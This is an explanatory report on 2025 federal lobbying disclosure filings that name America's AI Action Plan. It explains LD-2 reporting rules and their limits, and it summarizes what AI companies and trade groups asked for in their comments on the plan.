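# Federal lobbying reports naming America's AI Action Plan in 2025

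## What does a federal lobbying report disclose, and how was the AI Action Plan made?

"Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" is a 28-page statement of federal policy on artificial intelligence that the White House published on July 23, 2025. In February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science policy staff, had asked the public what the plan should contain. During those months, companies, trade groups and hired lobbying firms talked to federal officials about AI, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 required many of them to file public quarterly reports. Some of those reports name the plan. To interpret a mention, a reader needs to know what the law requires filers to disclose and what stage the plan had reached in the quarter the report covers.

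### Who has to register

The LDA covers only paid lobbying above a certain volume. Under the U.S. Code, a lobbyist is a person who works for a client for pay, makes more than one "lobbying contact", and spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A lobbying contact is a spoken or written communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about legislation, a rule, an executive order or any other federal program, policy or position. That list covers the Action Plan. Everyone on the staff of the Executive Office of the President, which includes OSTP, is a covered official. Elsewhere in the executive branch, covered officials are mainly top officials, political appointees and senior military officers, so a conversation with a career civil servant at the Commerce Department usually does not count as a lobbying contact.

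Registration also depends on how much money is involved. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), which the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate issue jointly, a lobbying firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less in a quarter for lobbying. An organization with its own lobbyists on payroll need not register if its lobbying expenses are $16,000 or less in a quarter. A law firm can also be exempt no matter how much the client pays. In an example from the guidance, one lawyer contacts officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25 percent but contacts no officials. Neither is a lobbyist under the Act, so the firm does not have to register.

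The party that registers, called the registrant, files a form called the LD-1 within 45 days, listing the issues on which it expects to lobby. The party it lobbies for is the client, and a company with in-house lobbyists is both registrant and client. The registrant then files a form called the LD-2 every quarter, reporting what its lobbyists worked on, until it ends the registration.

### What an LD-2 contains

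On the LD-2, the registrant picks one or more general issue codes, which are three-letter labels such as CPI for the computer industry or SCI for science and technology. For each code, the registrant describes the specific lobbying issues in line 16, a free-text field, then lists the houses of Congress and federal agencies contacted and the lobbyists who worked in that area. A report counts as naming the plan if its line 16 contains the words "AI Action Plan" or a clear variant of them.

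Each report gives a single dollar figure for all the lobbying it covers. A lobbying firm reports its income, and an organization with its own lobbyists reports its expenses. If the total is below $5,000, the filer ticks a box instead of entering an amount. Above that, the filer rounds to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000.

Under the guidance, a bill number alone is not enough for line 16, because a member of the public should be able to learn the client's specific issue from the report itself. An entry that reads only "artificial intelligence" seems to give too little detail. But in practice, filers choose their own words. The guidance does not have the force of law, and the two congressional offices that wrote it cannot enforce the Act, which is the job of the U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia.

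The form has no field for the client's position, so a company that urged the White House to override state AI laws and a group that urged it not to could file identical entries. Filers don't report when meetings took place, which officials attended or what anyone said. They also don't divide spending by issue. If a company spends $2 million in a quarter lobbying on taxes, trade and AI, it reports only the total, and outsiders can't tell whether the Action Plan accounted for half of that or a single phone call. Nor does the form match each topic to the agencies contacted about it. If line 16 lists a dozen topics under CPI, including the plan, and the next line lists the Senate, the Commerce Department and OSTP, the report doesn't show whether anyone raised the plan with OSTP.

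### Why a company could answer the White House without reporting it

OSTP gathered the public's views through a request for information (RFI), a published government call for comments. The statute fairly clearly excludes answers to the RFI (submissions) from its definition of lobbying contacts. Section 1602(8)(B) of title 2 lists nineteen exceptions, and clause (x) covers communications made "in response to a notice in the Federal Register" that solicits communications from the public, provided the sender directs them to the official whom the notice designates to receive them.

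The AI Action Plan notice fits the exemption. The Federal Register's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) invited comments from all interested parties and gave a postal address for the attention of Faisal D'Souza, an official at the coordination office for federal computing research (NITRD), which handled the process for OSTP. It also gave the email address of a shared mailbox. NITRD's online copy of the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) lists that mailbox as D'Souza's contact address, so emailed comments can also be read as addressed to an official. Clause (xiv), which exempts written comments filed in a public proceeding, probably offers a second basis.

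So a company could send the White House fifteen pages of requests, the most the notice allowed, and leave them off its LD-2. If it did nothing else, it had no reason to register. A missing LD-2 entry is therefore not evidence that a company made no requests.

The exemption covers only the communication itself, though, not other contacts on the same subject. A lobbyist who sent the same document to another White House adviser, or met OSTP staff to press its points, made a lobbying contact. Under U.S. House of Representatives guidance, an exempt communication still counts as "lobbying activity" when it supports contacts that are not exempt, and the cost of preparing it then belongs in the quarterly total. An early 2025 report that names the plan therefore suggests that the filer did more than submit a comment, but doesn't prove it, because a cautious filer may list an exempt submission anyway.

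Other clauses exempt written answers to an official's request for specific information, which could cover much of the communication between a company and the people drafting a policy, and statements for the record of a congressional hearing. The U.S. Senate's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025), the record of a September 10 hearing on the finished plan, includes a prepared statement from the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group. The association did not have to report that statement as a lobbying contact.

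### Why the totals cannot be added

A company with in-house lobbyists must include all its payments to outside lobbying firms in the expenses it reports. Each of those firms also files its own LD-2 for the company and reports the same fees as income. If a company spends $400,000 on its own staff and $100,000 on an outside firm, it reports $500,000 and the firm reports $100,000. Adding the two reports gives $600,000 for $500,000 of lobbying, because the firm's fees are counted twice.

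Trade association dues can also be counted twice. A company must include in its own total the share of its dues that the association spends on lobbying, and the association reports the same spending as its own. The safe course is to use only the client's own figure if it files a report, and the outside firms' income only if it doesn't.

Comparing totals between organizations is also unreliable. The LDA lets some filers use tax-law definitions of lobbying in place of its own, and those who do must include state and grassroots lobbying in their totals, so two companies with the same federal lobbying operation can report different sums.

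### How far auditors have checked the reports

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, tests a sample of LD-2s every year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO randomly selected 101 of the 71,497 reports filed for the last two quarters of 2024 and the first two of 2025, excluding those with no activity or with less than $5,000. It then interviewed the filers and asked for paperwork supporting the entries.

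Filers could document their income or expenses for an estimated 94 percent of reports, all their issue codes for 87 percent, and the individual lobbyists for 80 percent. They could fully document their contacts for 84 percent of reports that listed contacts with the Senate, 82 percent for the House and 81 percent for federal agencies. The margin of error is up to 10 percentage points, or 14 for the agencies. The LDA does not require filers to keep paperwork, so a filer without a record of a meeting may still have reported it correctly. GAO also estimated that about 22 percent of reports may have failed to disclose properly that a lobbyist had earlier held a senior government or congressional post, which is closer to a true error rate. Filers amended nine of the 101 reports after GAO contacted them.

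The audit has a large gap for anyone searching for the AI Action Plan, because the free text of line 16 is not among the elements GAO lists as checked. So nobody has measured how often filers leave out an issue they lobbied on, or list one they barely touched. The sample also ends in June 2025, before the plan came out, and GAO does not look for lobbyists who never registered.

Lobbyists face little threat of punishment. A violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $200,000, and a criminal conviction can bring up to five years in prison, but the U.S. Attorney's Office reported no civil or criminal enforcement action against lobbyists in 2025. The office routinely pursues people who filed nothing, which puts little pressure on anyone to give more detail on line 16.

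### From executive order to published plan

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23, 2025. The order gave the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser 180 days, or until July 22, to submit an action plan for sustaining American "dominance" in AI (Federal Register, 2025).

The RFI followed on February 6, with comments due by the end of March 15. It listed about twenty possible topics, including chips, data centers, intellectual property, and export controls. In the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), Lynne Parker, then OSTP's principal deputy director, said she looked forward to "incorporating" the public's ideas. The formal notice committed the government only to taking comments into consideration. It also required respondents to agree that the government could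 reuse the contents of their submissions "without attribution", so the plan could use a company's wording without crediting it.

Counts of the comments vary by date. *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives more than 8,700 as of March 18. In April the White House (2025) announced that OSTP had published over 10,000. The official collection at NITRD holds 10,068, after staff removed duplicates and off-topic messages. Only a small part came from organized interests. IAPP's *AI in every home* counts about 755 submissions from companies, associations, nonprofits, academics and non-federal governments, and attributes the rest to individuals.

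Less is public about the drafting. Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined OSTP in mid-April, played a large role in it, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. Ball told the legal affairs site Lawfare that the job on offer heavily involved leading the drafting. That places most of the writing between April and July, though others may have started earlier. *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, credits comments from other federal agencies with sharpening the text. It also thanks the public for its submissions, calling them "essential", but gives no example of a passage that a submission changed.

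The White House released the plan on July 23 together with three executive orders: 14318 on permits for data centers, 14319 against "woke AI" in government, and 14320 on exports of American AI. IAPP notes that the plan is advisory, while the orders bind federal agencies. A company with a stake in data center permits might well have cared more about Order 14318 than the plan, and named only the order on its LD-2.

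### Matching the quarters to the stages

An LD-2 is due 20 days after the quarter ends, or on the next business day, which gives the following calendar.

| Quarter of 2025 | Report due | Stage of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Q1, January to March | April 21, 2025 | Executive Order 14179; the RFI and the whole comment period |
| Q2, April to June | July 21, 2025 | Publication of the comments; most of the drafting |
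| Q3, July to September | October 20, 2025 | The last 22 days before release; the release itself; the first ten weeks of follow-up |
| Q4, October to December | January 20, 2026 | Follow-up only |

Lobbying in the second quarter had the best chance of reaching the drafters. Reports for that quarter were due two days before the plan came out, so filers who met the deadline were describing a plan the public had not yet seen.

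Q3 reports are hard to interpret because the quarter includes lobbying from both before and after the plan's release. A lobbyist who pressed OSTP for a late change on July 10 and one who called a Senate office in September to ask what the plan meant would both write "AI Action Plan" on line 16, and the form doesn't give the dates of their contacts. By Q4 the text was final, but lobbyists could still try to influence the details and implementation. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) advised businesses in July to watch for further requests for information as a chance to influence the details, and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) was still asking in January how Congress could support the plan's implementation.

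Those further requests make vague entries harder to interpret. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* concerns a separate OSTP request, open from April 29 to May 29, 2025, on a strategic plan for AI research. Under the Action Plan itself, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), OSTP was to issue another request, on federal regulations that hinder AI. A Q2 report that mentions only an "OSTP RFI on AI" could therefore refer to the research plan rather than the Action Plan.

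## Which 2025 reports name the plan, and which do not?

Oracle, the database and cloud company, named the AI Action Plan in its quarterly lobbying report (LD-2) for the fourth quarter of 2025. Of the LD-2s found in a search, it is the only one with a known filer that names the plan. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, listed the three companion executive orders in its third-quarter report but not the plan itself. OpenAI and several others listed only general subjects such as "artificial intelligence". The search found no first- or second-quarter report that names the White House's request for information.

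This list includes only the filings located. Filers submit tens of thousands of LD-2s a year, and the table below compares just seven of them, plus one LD-1. A full count would require a text search of line 16 across the whole official database.

### Oracle's fourth-quarter report, line by line

Oracle's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on January 20, 2026, lists "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence Action Plan" under five of its fifteen issue codes: CPI (computer industry), DEF (defense), GOV (government issues), ENG (energy) and ENV (environment). The GOV entry seems the most likely to concern the plan itself, because it is the only one of the five in which Oracle listed OSTP, the office that gathered comments for the plan.

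On line 16 of that entry, Oracle listed eight topics. Two are executive orders, one on cybersecurity and the other Order 14179, which commissioned the plan. The rest are government IT modernization, security standards for cloud purchases, software licensing, the plan, AI research and export controls, and rules for buying from several cloud providers at once. Judging by the neighboring topics, Oracle probably cared about how federal agencies buy software and cloud services, which it sells to them. But the phrase "issues related to" could cover any part of the 28-page plan, and Oracle didn't say whether it wanted something changed, funded or left as is.

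Line 17 lists nine bodies: the Senate, the House, the Executive Office of the President, OSTP, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the federal personnel and procurement agencies, and the Commerce and Homeland Security departments. Eight topics and nine bodies make 72 possible pairings, and the form doesn't show which took place. One conversation with OSTP about cloud security would have been enough to put it on the list. Oracle also listed OSTP under telecommunications, where the plan doesn't appear. Nor does an entry that omits OSTP rule out contact with it. OSTP is part of the Executive Office of the President, which Oracle listed in all five entries that name the plan, so OSTP staff may have discussed the plan with Oracle in connection with energy or defense.

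Line 18 names six lobbyists. The same six appear under CPI and DEF, so the names don't help identify who handled the plan.

Oracle's shorter entries are more informative. Under ENV, it listed only AI data centers and the plan as topics, and named the Environmental Protection Agency along with Congress and the Executive Office. Under ENG, it listed Order 14179, power generation for AI data centers, and the plan. These entries suggest that Oracle raised the plan in connection with electricity and environmental rules for data centers. Under CPI, the same words about the plan are twelfth in a list of 24 topics, next to a list of twelve bodies, so almost nothing can be inferred from them.

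The plan was already final, so Oracle must have been lobbying on how agencies would carry it out or what Congress might do about it. The company also listed Orders 14318 (data center permits) and 14320 (AI exports) separately under CPI, so it didn't treat the plan and the orders as one topic. Its reports for the first three quarters are the ones to check for any attempt to influence the plan's text.

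### A registration and an anonymous entry

Anthropic's outside lobbyists named the plan, although the company did not. Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists Anthropic as the client and puts "America's AI Action Plan" first among the specific issues, followed by AI safety, national security, export controls, energy and infrastructure. The issue codes are CPI and ENG. The registration took effect on November 1, and the firm signed it on December 1. Four of the firm's six lobbyists listed earlier jobs in the White House or on the National Security Council staff.

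That registration is an LD-1, though, which covers both "current and anticipated" issues and has no field for the officials contacted. Only Fierce's fourth-quarter LD-2 could show whether anyone at the firm lobbied on the plan. The registration also shows why searching only a company's own reports can mislead. Anthropic's fourth-quarter report mentions neither the plan nor the orders, so someone who read only that report might conclude that the company had lost interest, even though it hired Fierce that quarter and the plan is the first issue listed in the firm's registration.

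The website congress.wiki, which compiles lobbying entries by subject, includes another mention of the plan under the computer industry. The entry reads "White House AI Action Plan; AI Regulation", but the site doesn't show the filer or the quarter. Another entry on the same page mentions an RFI on the "American AI Export Program", a separate call for comments tied to Order 14320. A search for "AI" and "RFI" would return it by mistake. A third filer wrote "Protecting state AI law enforcement", which comes close to stating a position.

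### Reports that list orders but not the plan

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the third quarter does not contain the words "AI Action Plan", but it lists all three companion orders by number and title, under both CPI and SCI (science and technology). It also lists Order 14277, on AI education, and the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would make US chipmakers serve American buyers before foreign ones. The company reported contacting both houses of Congress, the White House Office, and the Commerce, Energy and Interior departments on these topics.

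Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that Anthropic had lobbied on "Trump's AI action plan executive orders", and listed four, on education, data centers, "woke AI" and AI exports. Axios added the reference to the plan, which Anthropic's lobbying report doesn't name. The description is fair for the last three orders, which came out on the same day as the plan, but not for the education order, which dates from April. The slip is small for a news summary, but anyone relying on it to count the reports that name the plan would count one too many.

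It is harder to tell whether Anthropic lobbied on the plan in substance. The three orders turn parts of the plan into instructions to agencies, so an August meeting about data center permits could have covered both the plan and an order. The order numbers don't show when the lobbying took place either. The orders were numbered only after the president signed them on July 23, but Anthropic completed its report on October 20 and could have used the numbers to describe a conversation from early July.

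Other entries in the same report are much less detailed. Under health, government issues and tax, Anthropic described its lobbying only as "Artificial Intelligence". The health entry lists one lobbyist and one body, the White House Office, so someone from Anthropic apparently talked to the White House about AI and health care in the quarter when the plan came out.

Tory Sendek's *Lobbying Report* (2025), which a Washington lobbying firm filed for a client for the second quarter, comes closest to an early mention of the plan. Sendek signed it on July 21, two days before the plan's release. It describes lobbying on AI development and deployment, "including issues related to Executive Order 14179". That order commissioned the plan, so the firm may well have been lobbying on the draft. The order also required OMB to revise its memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Those memoranda are at least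 as plausible a subject, because the firm also listed software procurement as a topic and OMB among the bodies it contacted.

The issue codes in this report are uninformative because the firm entered the same three topics and the same eight government bodies under all five codes. The AI order therefore appears under taxation, and the expiring tax cuts appear under science. Oracle, by contrast, adjusted its topics to each code, which is the only reason its energy and environment entries support any inference.

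### Reports that stay general

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the fourth quarter of 2025 names no plan, bill or order. It reports $890,000 in lobbying expenses. Under the computer industry code (CPI), the company described its work as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Under the science and technology code (SCI), it replaced copyright with privacy, and under the copyright and patent code (CPT), it listed only AI and copyright. Its contacts included the White House Office and the Commerce and Labor departments, so the plan could have come up, but nothing in the report indicates that it did.

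OpenAI's wording seems fairly fixed. Axios' *AI+ Government* gives nearly the same list of subjects in an item on the company's report for the first quarter of 2026. If a filer uses the same phrase every quarter, the phrase can't show when the filer took up or dropped a particular policy, and the lack of a reference to the plan means little.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the fourth quarter also mentions neither the plan nor the companion orders, though it is far more specific than OpenAI's. It lists two bills by number, the federal rule on AI chip exports, and subjects such as copyright, AI safety and research computing. This specificity makes the omission a little more meaningful, because Anthropic had listed the orders three months earlier and probably would have listed them again if they had still been a priority.

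A third-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2025), which the address suggests was filed by the technology trade group TechNet, includes "Artificial Intelligence" in a list of twelve topics under CPI. The plan was released that quarter, and the group reported contacts with OSTP, the office that handled the comments. It listed those contacts only under trade, where the topics include digital services taxes and export controls.

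Israel Klein's *Lobbying Report* (2025) covers the first quarter, which included the whole comment period. Klein, a former aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, described the subject as "issues related to artificial intelligence" and listed contacts only with the Senate and the House. These lobbyists therefore reported no contact with the White House for the client, though the client could still have sent OSTP an exempt submission.

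The US Chamber of Commerce's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the same quarter lists two AI topics under CPT: possible legislation on AI and intellectual property, and federal guidance on who counts as the inventor when AI helps with an invention. The table omits the report because a copyright entry doesn't show whether the Chamber named the RFI under another code. The Chamber's reports are a good place to look for a mention of the RFI, since the Chamber often cites proposed rules by date and Federal Register page.

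| Group | Filer | Period | Wording | Issue codes | Bodies contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the plan | Oracle | Q4 | "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence Action Plan" | CPI, DEF, GOV, ENG, ENV | Congress and the Executive Office under all five; OSTP under GOV; other agencies vary |
| Names the plan (LD-1) | Fierce Government Relations, for Anthropic | From November 1 | "America's AI Action Plan" | CPI, ENG | No such field on the form |
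| Companion orders only | Anthropic | Q3 | Orders 14318, 14319 and 14320 | CPI, SCI | Congress, White House Office, Commerce, Energy, Interior |
| Commissioning order only | Sendek's firm | Q2 | Order 14179 | TAX, BUD, SCI, ENG, CPI | Congress, Executive Office, OMB, Education, Energy, Justice, General Services Administration |
| General | Anthropic | Q4 | AI safety, infrastructure, copyright and others; two bills | CPI, SCI | Congress, White House Office, Commerce |
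| General | OpenAI | Q4 | "Artificial intelligence", with cloud, cybersecurity, copyright, privacy | CPI, CPT, SCI | Congress, White House Office, Commerce, Labor |
| General | TechNet (apparent filer) | Q3 | "Artificial Intelligence"; "Copyright issues related to AI" | CPI, CPT | Congress, White House Office |
| General | Klein's client | Q1 | "Issues related to artificial intelligence (AI)" | CPI, DEF, CSP, SCI | Congress |

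### The large companies missing from the table

The biggest technology spenders are absent because the search didn't find their filings. According to Axios, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, Amazon $4.4 million, Google $3.6 million, Apple $2.5 million and Microsoft $2 million. The chipmaker Nvidia spent $1.9 million, three times its second-quarter figure, and its rival AMD $1.5 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $1.3 million.

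Axios also listed some of the issues these companies reported, including export controls, energy and quantum computing for Nvidia, and digital assets and open-source AI for Andreessen Horowitz. The plan isn't among those issues, but this is weak evidence that the reports don't name it, because the same article described Anthropic's report loosely. These companies can't be placed in any of the groups until someone checks their line 16 entries. Neither can three trade groups whose reports weren't found: BSA, which represents software companies, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA).

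That check requires more than one search phrase. Searching for "AI Action Plan" would miss Oracle, which spelled out "Artificial Intelligence". Order numbers are unreliable too, because Oracle gave the education order as 14772 instead of 14277. The Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026), an advocacy group, wrote "artifical intelligence" in its fourth-quarter report, so a search for the correct spelling would miss that entry.

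### How much AI lobbying there was

Reports that name the plan make up a small part of AI lobbying. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI issues in 2025, or 26 percent of the 13,699 federal lobbyists active that year. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55, Intuit with 51 and Amazon with 48.

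Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that favors regulating AI, counted lobbyists by searching the House's lobbying data for reports that mention artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers. Nine in ten of the 2025 lobbyists it found matched the search for artificial intelligence or a variant such as "AI". The count includes lobbyists for both Oracle and OpenAI, as well as people who worked only on self-driving cars, so it doesn't show how many people lobbied on the plan. Public Citizen also cautions that these lobbyists work on many other issues.

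Lobbying income is even harder to attribute. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reported that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million on AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025. Since LD-2s don't divide income by issue, the figure probably includes fees for work unrelated to AI. Some of the growth may also come from relabeling existing work. Adam Kovacevich, head of the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that people who had done any tech policy lobbying had probably "rebranded" themselves as AI lobbyists.

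Anthropic's lobbying spending rose quickly. The filings that LegiList has compiled show $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025, $920,000 in the second (after an amendment), $1,010,000 in the third and $840,000 in the fourth. The total for the year was $3.13 million, up from $720,000 in 2024. Spending peaked in the third quarter, when the plan and the three orders came out, but Anthropic was also lobbying on chip exports and the GAIN AI Act that quarter.

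## What did the companies and trade groups ask for?

The submissions are the main public evidence of what filers wanted, because lobbying reports don't record it. Anthropic (2025) sent its submission on March 6, and OpenAI (2025) and Google (2025) sent theirs on March 13. All three asked for more electricity for data centers, faster federal purchasing of AI and a government able to test models for dangerous capabilities. They disagreed about chip exports and about whether testing should ever be mandatory. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School study (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), describes the requests of many other filers, including Meta and Microsoft.

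### State AI laws

OpenAI proposed giving liability protection to companies that voluntarily work with a single federal office on the risks and capabilities of their models. The protection would include preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models (the most capable ones). OpenAI presented this as relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year, but the preemption it specified is narrower, and its only example is SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress, so the White House could do little more than support the idea.

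Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, without proposing anything in exchange. It also asked for a national approach to privacy. According to Carvão and colleagues, Meta and venture capital firms also wanted preemption. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the federal government should take the lead in regulating the market for AI models because that market is national.

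The trade groups' positions are harder to determine. Mitchell (2025) reported in *BSA Urges White House to Advocate for Streamlined Standards, International Engagement* that BSA asked for "one, harmonized, flexible, and workable standard". BSA said different rules from every agency and all 50 states would be confusing. Carvão and colleagues count BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce as supporters of preemption, though asking for one standard is vaguer than asking to override state law. SIIA was more direct. Before the RFI came out, its *Policy Recommendations for the Trump Transitional Team* (2024) asked for federal policies that "preempt a patchwork" of state AI regulations.

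Anthropic made no request about state law, so the Harvard study's conclusion that technology companies large and small all call for preemption is too broad. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that state legislatures had already begun working on fairness.

### Copyright and training data

AI developers train their models on huge amounts of text and images, much of it copyrighted. They defend this as fair use, a legal doctrine that allows some uses of a copyrighted work without the owner's permission.

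OpenAI asked the government to preserve that position, but it didn't ask for a new law. It wanted officials to resist restrictive foreign copyright rules, assess how much data American developers can get, make more government data available, and weigh in on lawsuits where "pro-innovation principles are at risk". Its main argument was that the race with China is "effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on everything and American ones can't. Whether that is true depends on how much worse a model would be if it were trained only on licensed and public-domain material, which OpenAI didn't estimate.

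Google also defended fair use and exceptions for text and data mining. It said these let developers use public material without much effect on rights holders and avoid long, unpredictable negotiations. It wanted privacy law to exempt publicly available information for the same reason. Meta went further, asking President Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Courts decide fair use cases, so such an order would probably have signaled the government's view without settling the question.

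BSA (2025) asked for fair use in AI training and for copyright protection of AI outputs that involve enough human creativity. On May 8, after the comment period had closed, it sent a separate submission on AI and copyright to the heads of the patent office and OSTP.

Publishers took the other side on copyright. The Association of American Publishers asked the administration to reject expanded fair use arguments, promote licensing deals, condemn the use of pirate sites for AI training, and work with Congress on transparency requirements, according to Publishers Weekly's *AAP Urges White House to Prioritize Copyright in AI Action Plan*. The News/Media Alliance, which represents news publishers, also sent comments, according to Just Security's survey of the responses. The main disagreement is over whether licensing can work at the scale AI training needs. The book publishers treated licensing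 as a market the government should encourage, while Google described negotiating with rights holders as an obstacle. Anthropic made no requests about copyright.

### Chip export controls

The industry disagreed most sharply over the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 under President Biden. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few limits on buying advanced AI chips, China and other adversaries faced strict controls, and the countries in between faced caps.

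Anthropic wanted to tighten the rule. A buyer in a middle-tier country could order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $40 million, without review, and these orders didn't count toward the country's cap. Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this and asked for a lower threshold, though it didn't propose a number. It also wanted countries with a high smuggling risk to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. Finally, it asked the administration to restrict the H20, a chip made for sale to China that existing controls didn't cover. The H20 is weaker than the H100 for initial training but very good at generating text, which developers need for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

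OpenAI would have kept the three tiers but moved many countries up, leaving in the middle tier only those with a record of letting controlled chips leak to China or its allies. It would also have removed the caps on computing power. If a company in a middle-tier country with no such record wanted 1,500 H100s, Anthropic's proposal might have put the order under review, while OpenAI's could have moved the country to the top tier.

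The two were closer on China itself. OpenAI suggested that controls could expand to the chips needed for large-scale text generation and reinforcement learning, which seems to describe the H20 well.

Google objected to the rule more broadly, saying it might impose "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", and promised a detailed analysis in a separate comment process. The US Chamber of Commerce supported targeted controls but warned that heavy requirements would put American companies at a disadvantage, according to Carvão and colleagues. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* reported that SIIA also thought heavy-handed controls might hurt American competitiveness more than they hurt adversaries.

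Almost everyone supported giving more resources to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Anthropic, Google and the Chamber all asked for this. But the office could use those resources to enforce a strict rule or to process licenses faster under a loose one. Google wanted faster licensing under a loose rule, and it also wanted the office to catch smugglers.

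### Energy and permitting

Anthropic asked for the most specific target, 50 additional gigawatts of power dedicated to the AI industry by 2027. It projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by then. Google cited a forecast that data center demand for AI would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. The periods don't match exactly, but Anthropic's request for the United States was larger than the worldwide increase in that forecast.

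The three developers all asked for faster permits and new transmission lines. OpenAI listed the most ways to achieve this. It proposed a "National Transmission Highway Act" modeled on the 1956 interstate highway law, and special economic zones where AI infrastructure could skip some federal environmental review. It also suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government prioritize certain orders, to move data centers ahead in the queue for gas turbines and transformers.

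OpenAI also wanted government financial support through tax credits, loans, a sovereign wealth fund and commitments to buy computing power, arguing that newcomers can't match the capital of the established cloud companies. Google more modestly asked for federal and state tools to reduce the risk of investing in advanced power generation and grid technology. Amazon also put new transmission and generation first in its submission, according to Carvão and colleagues.

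### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it, so the model is hard to control after its release. Meta, which develops the open-weight Llama models, told the White House that open models were the foundation of American leadership. According to Carvão and colleagues, Meta used its submission to oppose export controls on open model weights, ask the government to help spread American open models abroad, and promote their use in national security work. IBM argued that open models can be safer because more people examine them and find their flaws. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, asked the administration to favor open models for the government's own use.

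OpenAI called open versus closed "a false choice" and said that controls on weights, "if any", should balance protecting American technology against spreading it. Anthropic asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights", but didn't say which ones or whether they should include openly published models. It cited an open Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, which had answered most questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's tests, even when the intent was plainly malicious. It concluded that the government should be able to test such models quickly. The Harvard study describes Anthropic as viewing openness itself as a security risk, which is a plausible inference, but Anthropic didn't say so in its submission.

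### Government purchasing

The developers asked the federal government, a potential customer, to buy more AI. Anthropic wanted the administration to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to each one. It suggested starting with large programs such as tax processing and veterans' health care.

OpenAI focused on FedRAMP, the security approval that cloud services need before agencies can use them. OpenAI says approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. It proposed a faster path for vendors that meet set criteria, such as incorporation in the United States and a model of their own that ranks in the top 20 on a recognized benchmark. That path would help OpenAI more than a small vendor that builds on someone else's model. OpenAI also asked for quicker facility clearances and for funding to build custom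 models trained on classified data.

Google also wanted faster approvals, but much of its section is about competition among suppliers. It asked for rules letting agencies move data between cloud providers and use several at once, and for action against "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices". According to Carvão and colleagues, Microsoft urged defense and intelligence agencies to adopt American AI models and pointed to its own cloud services for classified work. BSA put efficient federal adoption of AI first among its five recommendations.

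Oracle's LD-2 also lists software licensing and the use of several cloud providers alongside the AI Action Plan. It has not been established whether Oracle answered the RFI, or what it told the White House about these two issues. Oracle isn't among the 16 large technology companies in the Harvard study, which is weak evidence either way. Readers can check for a response in NITRD's published collection.

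### Testing for national security risks

All three developers wanted the government to be able to test frontier models for uses such as building biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. They differed on what companies should have to do.

Under OpenAI's plan, participation would be "purely voluntary". The government would attract companies by offering easier access to contracts, classified threat intelligence and the liability protection described above. Google also asked for voluntary evaluations, led by the Commerce Department and its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It wanted other countries to accept the results, so that a developer tested by its home government would not have to repeat the tests in every market. Google opposed disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets, and it didn't want developers to be liable when customers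 misuse their models.

Anthropic wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers including Anthropic "should be required" to test for them. Its immediate requests were for the means to gather that evidence: keeping the AI Safety Institute (the Commerce Department's model-testing office), having NIST and the security agencies develop evaluations, and giving the government classified computing facilities to run them. Carvão and colleagues treat this as advocacy of mandatory evaluations, though they also quote the condition. Even with the condition, Anthropic went further than OpenAI, which proposed incentives for companies to take part voluntarily.

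Anthropic also wanted better protection against theft of its own and other developers' models. It asked for intelligence agencies to share information about threats with the companies and for new security standards for AI computing clusters.

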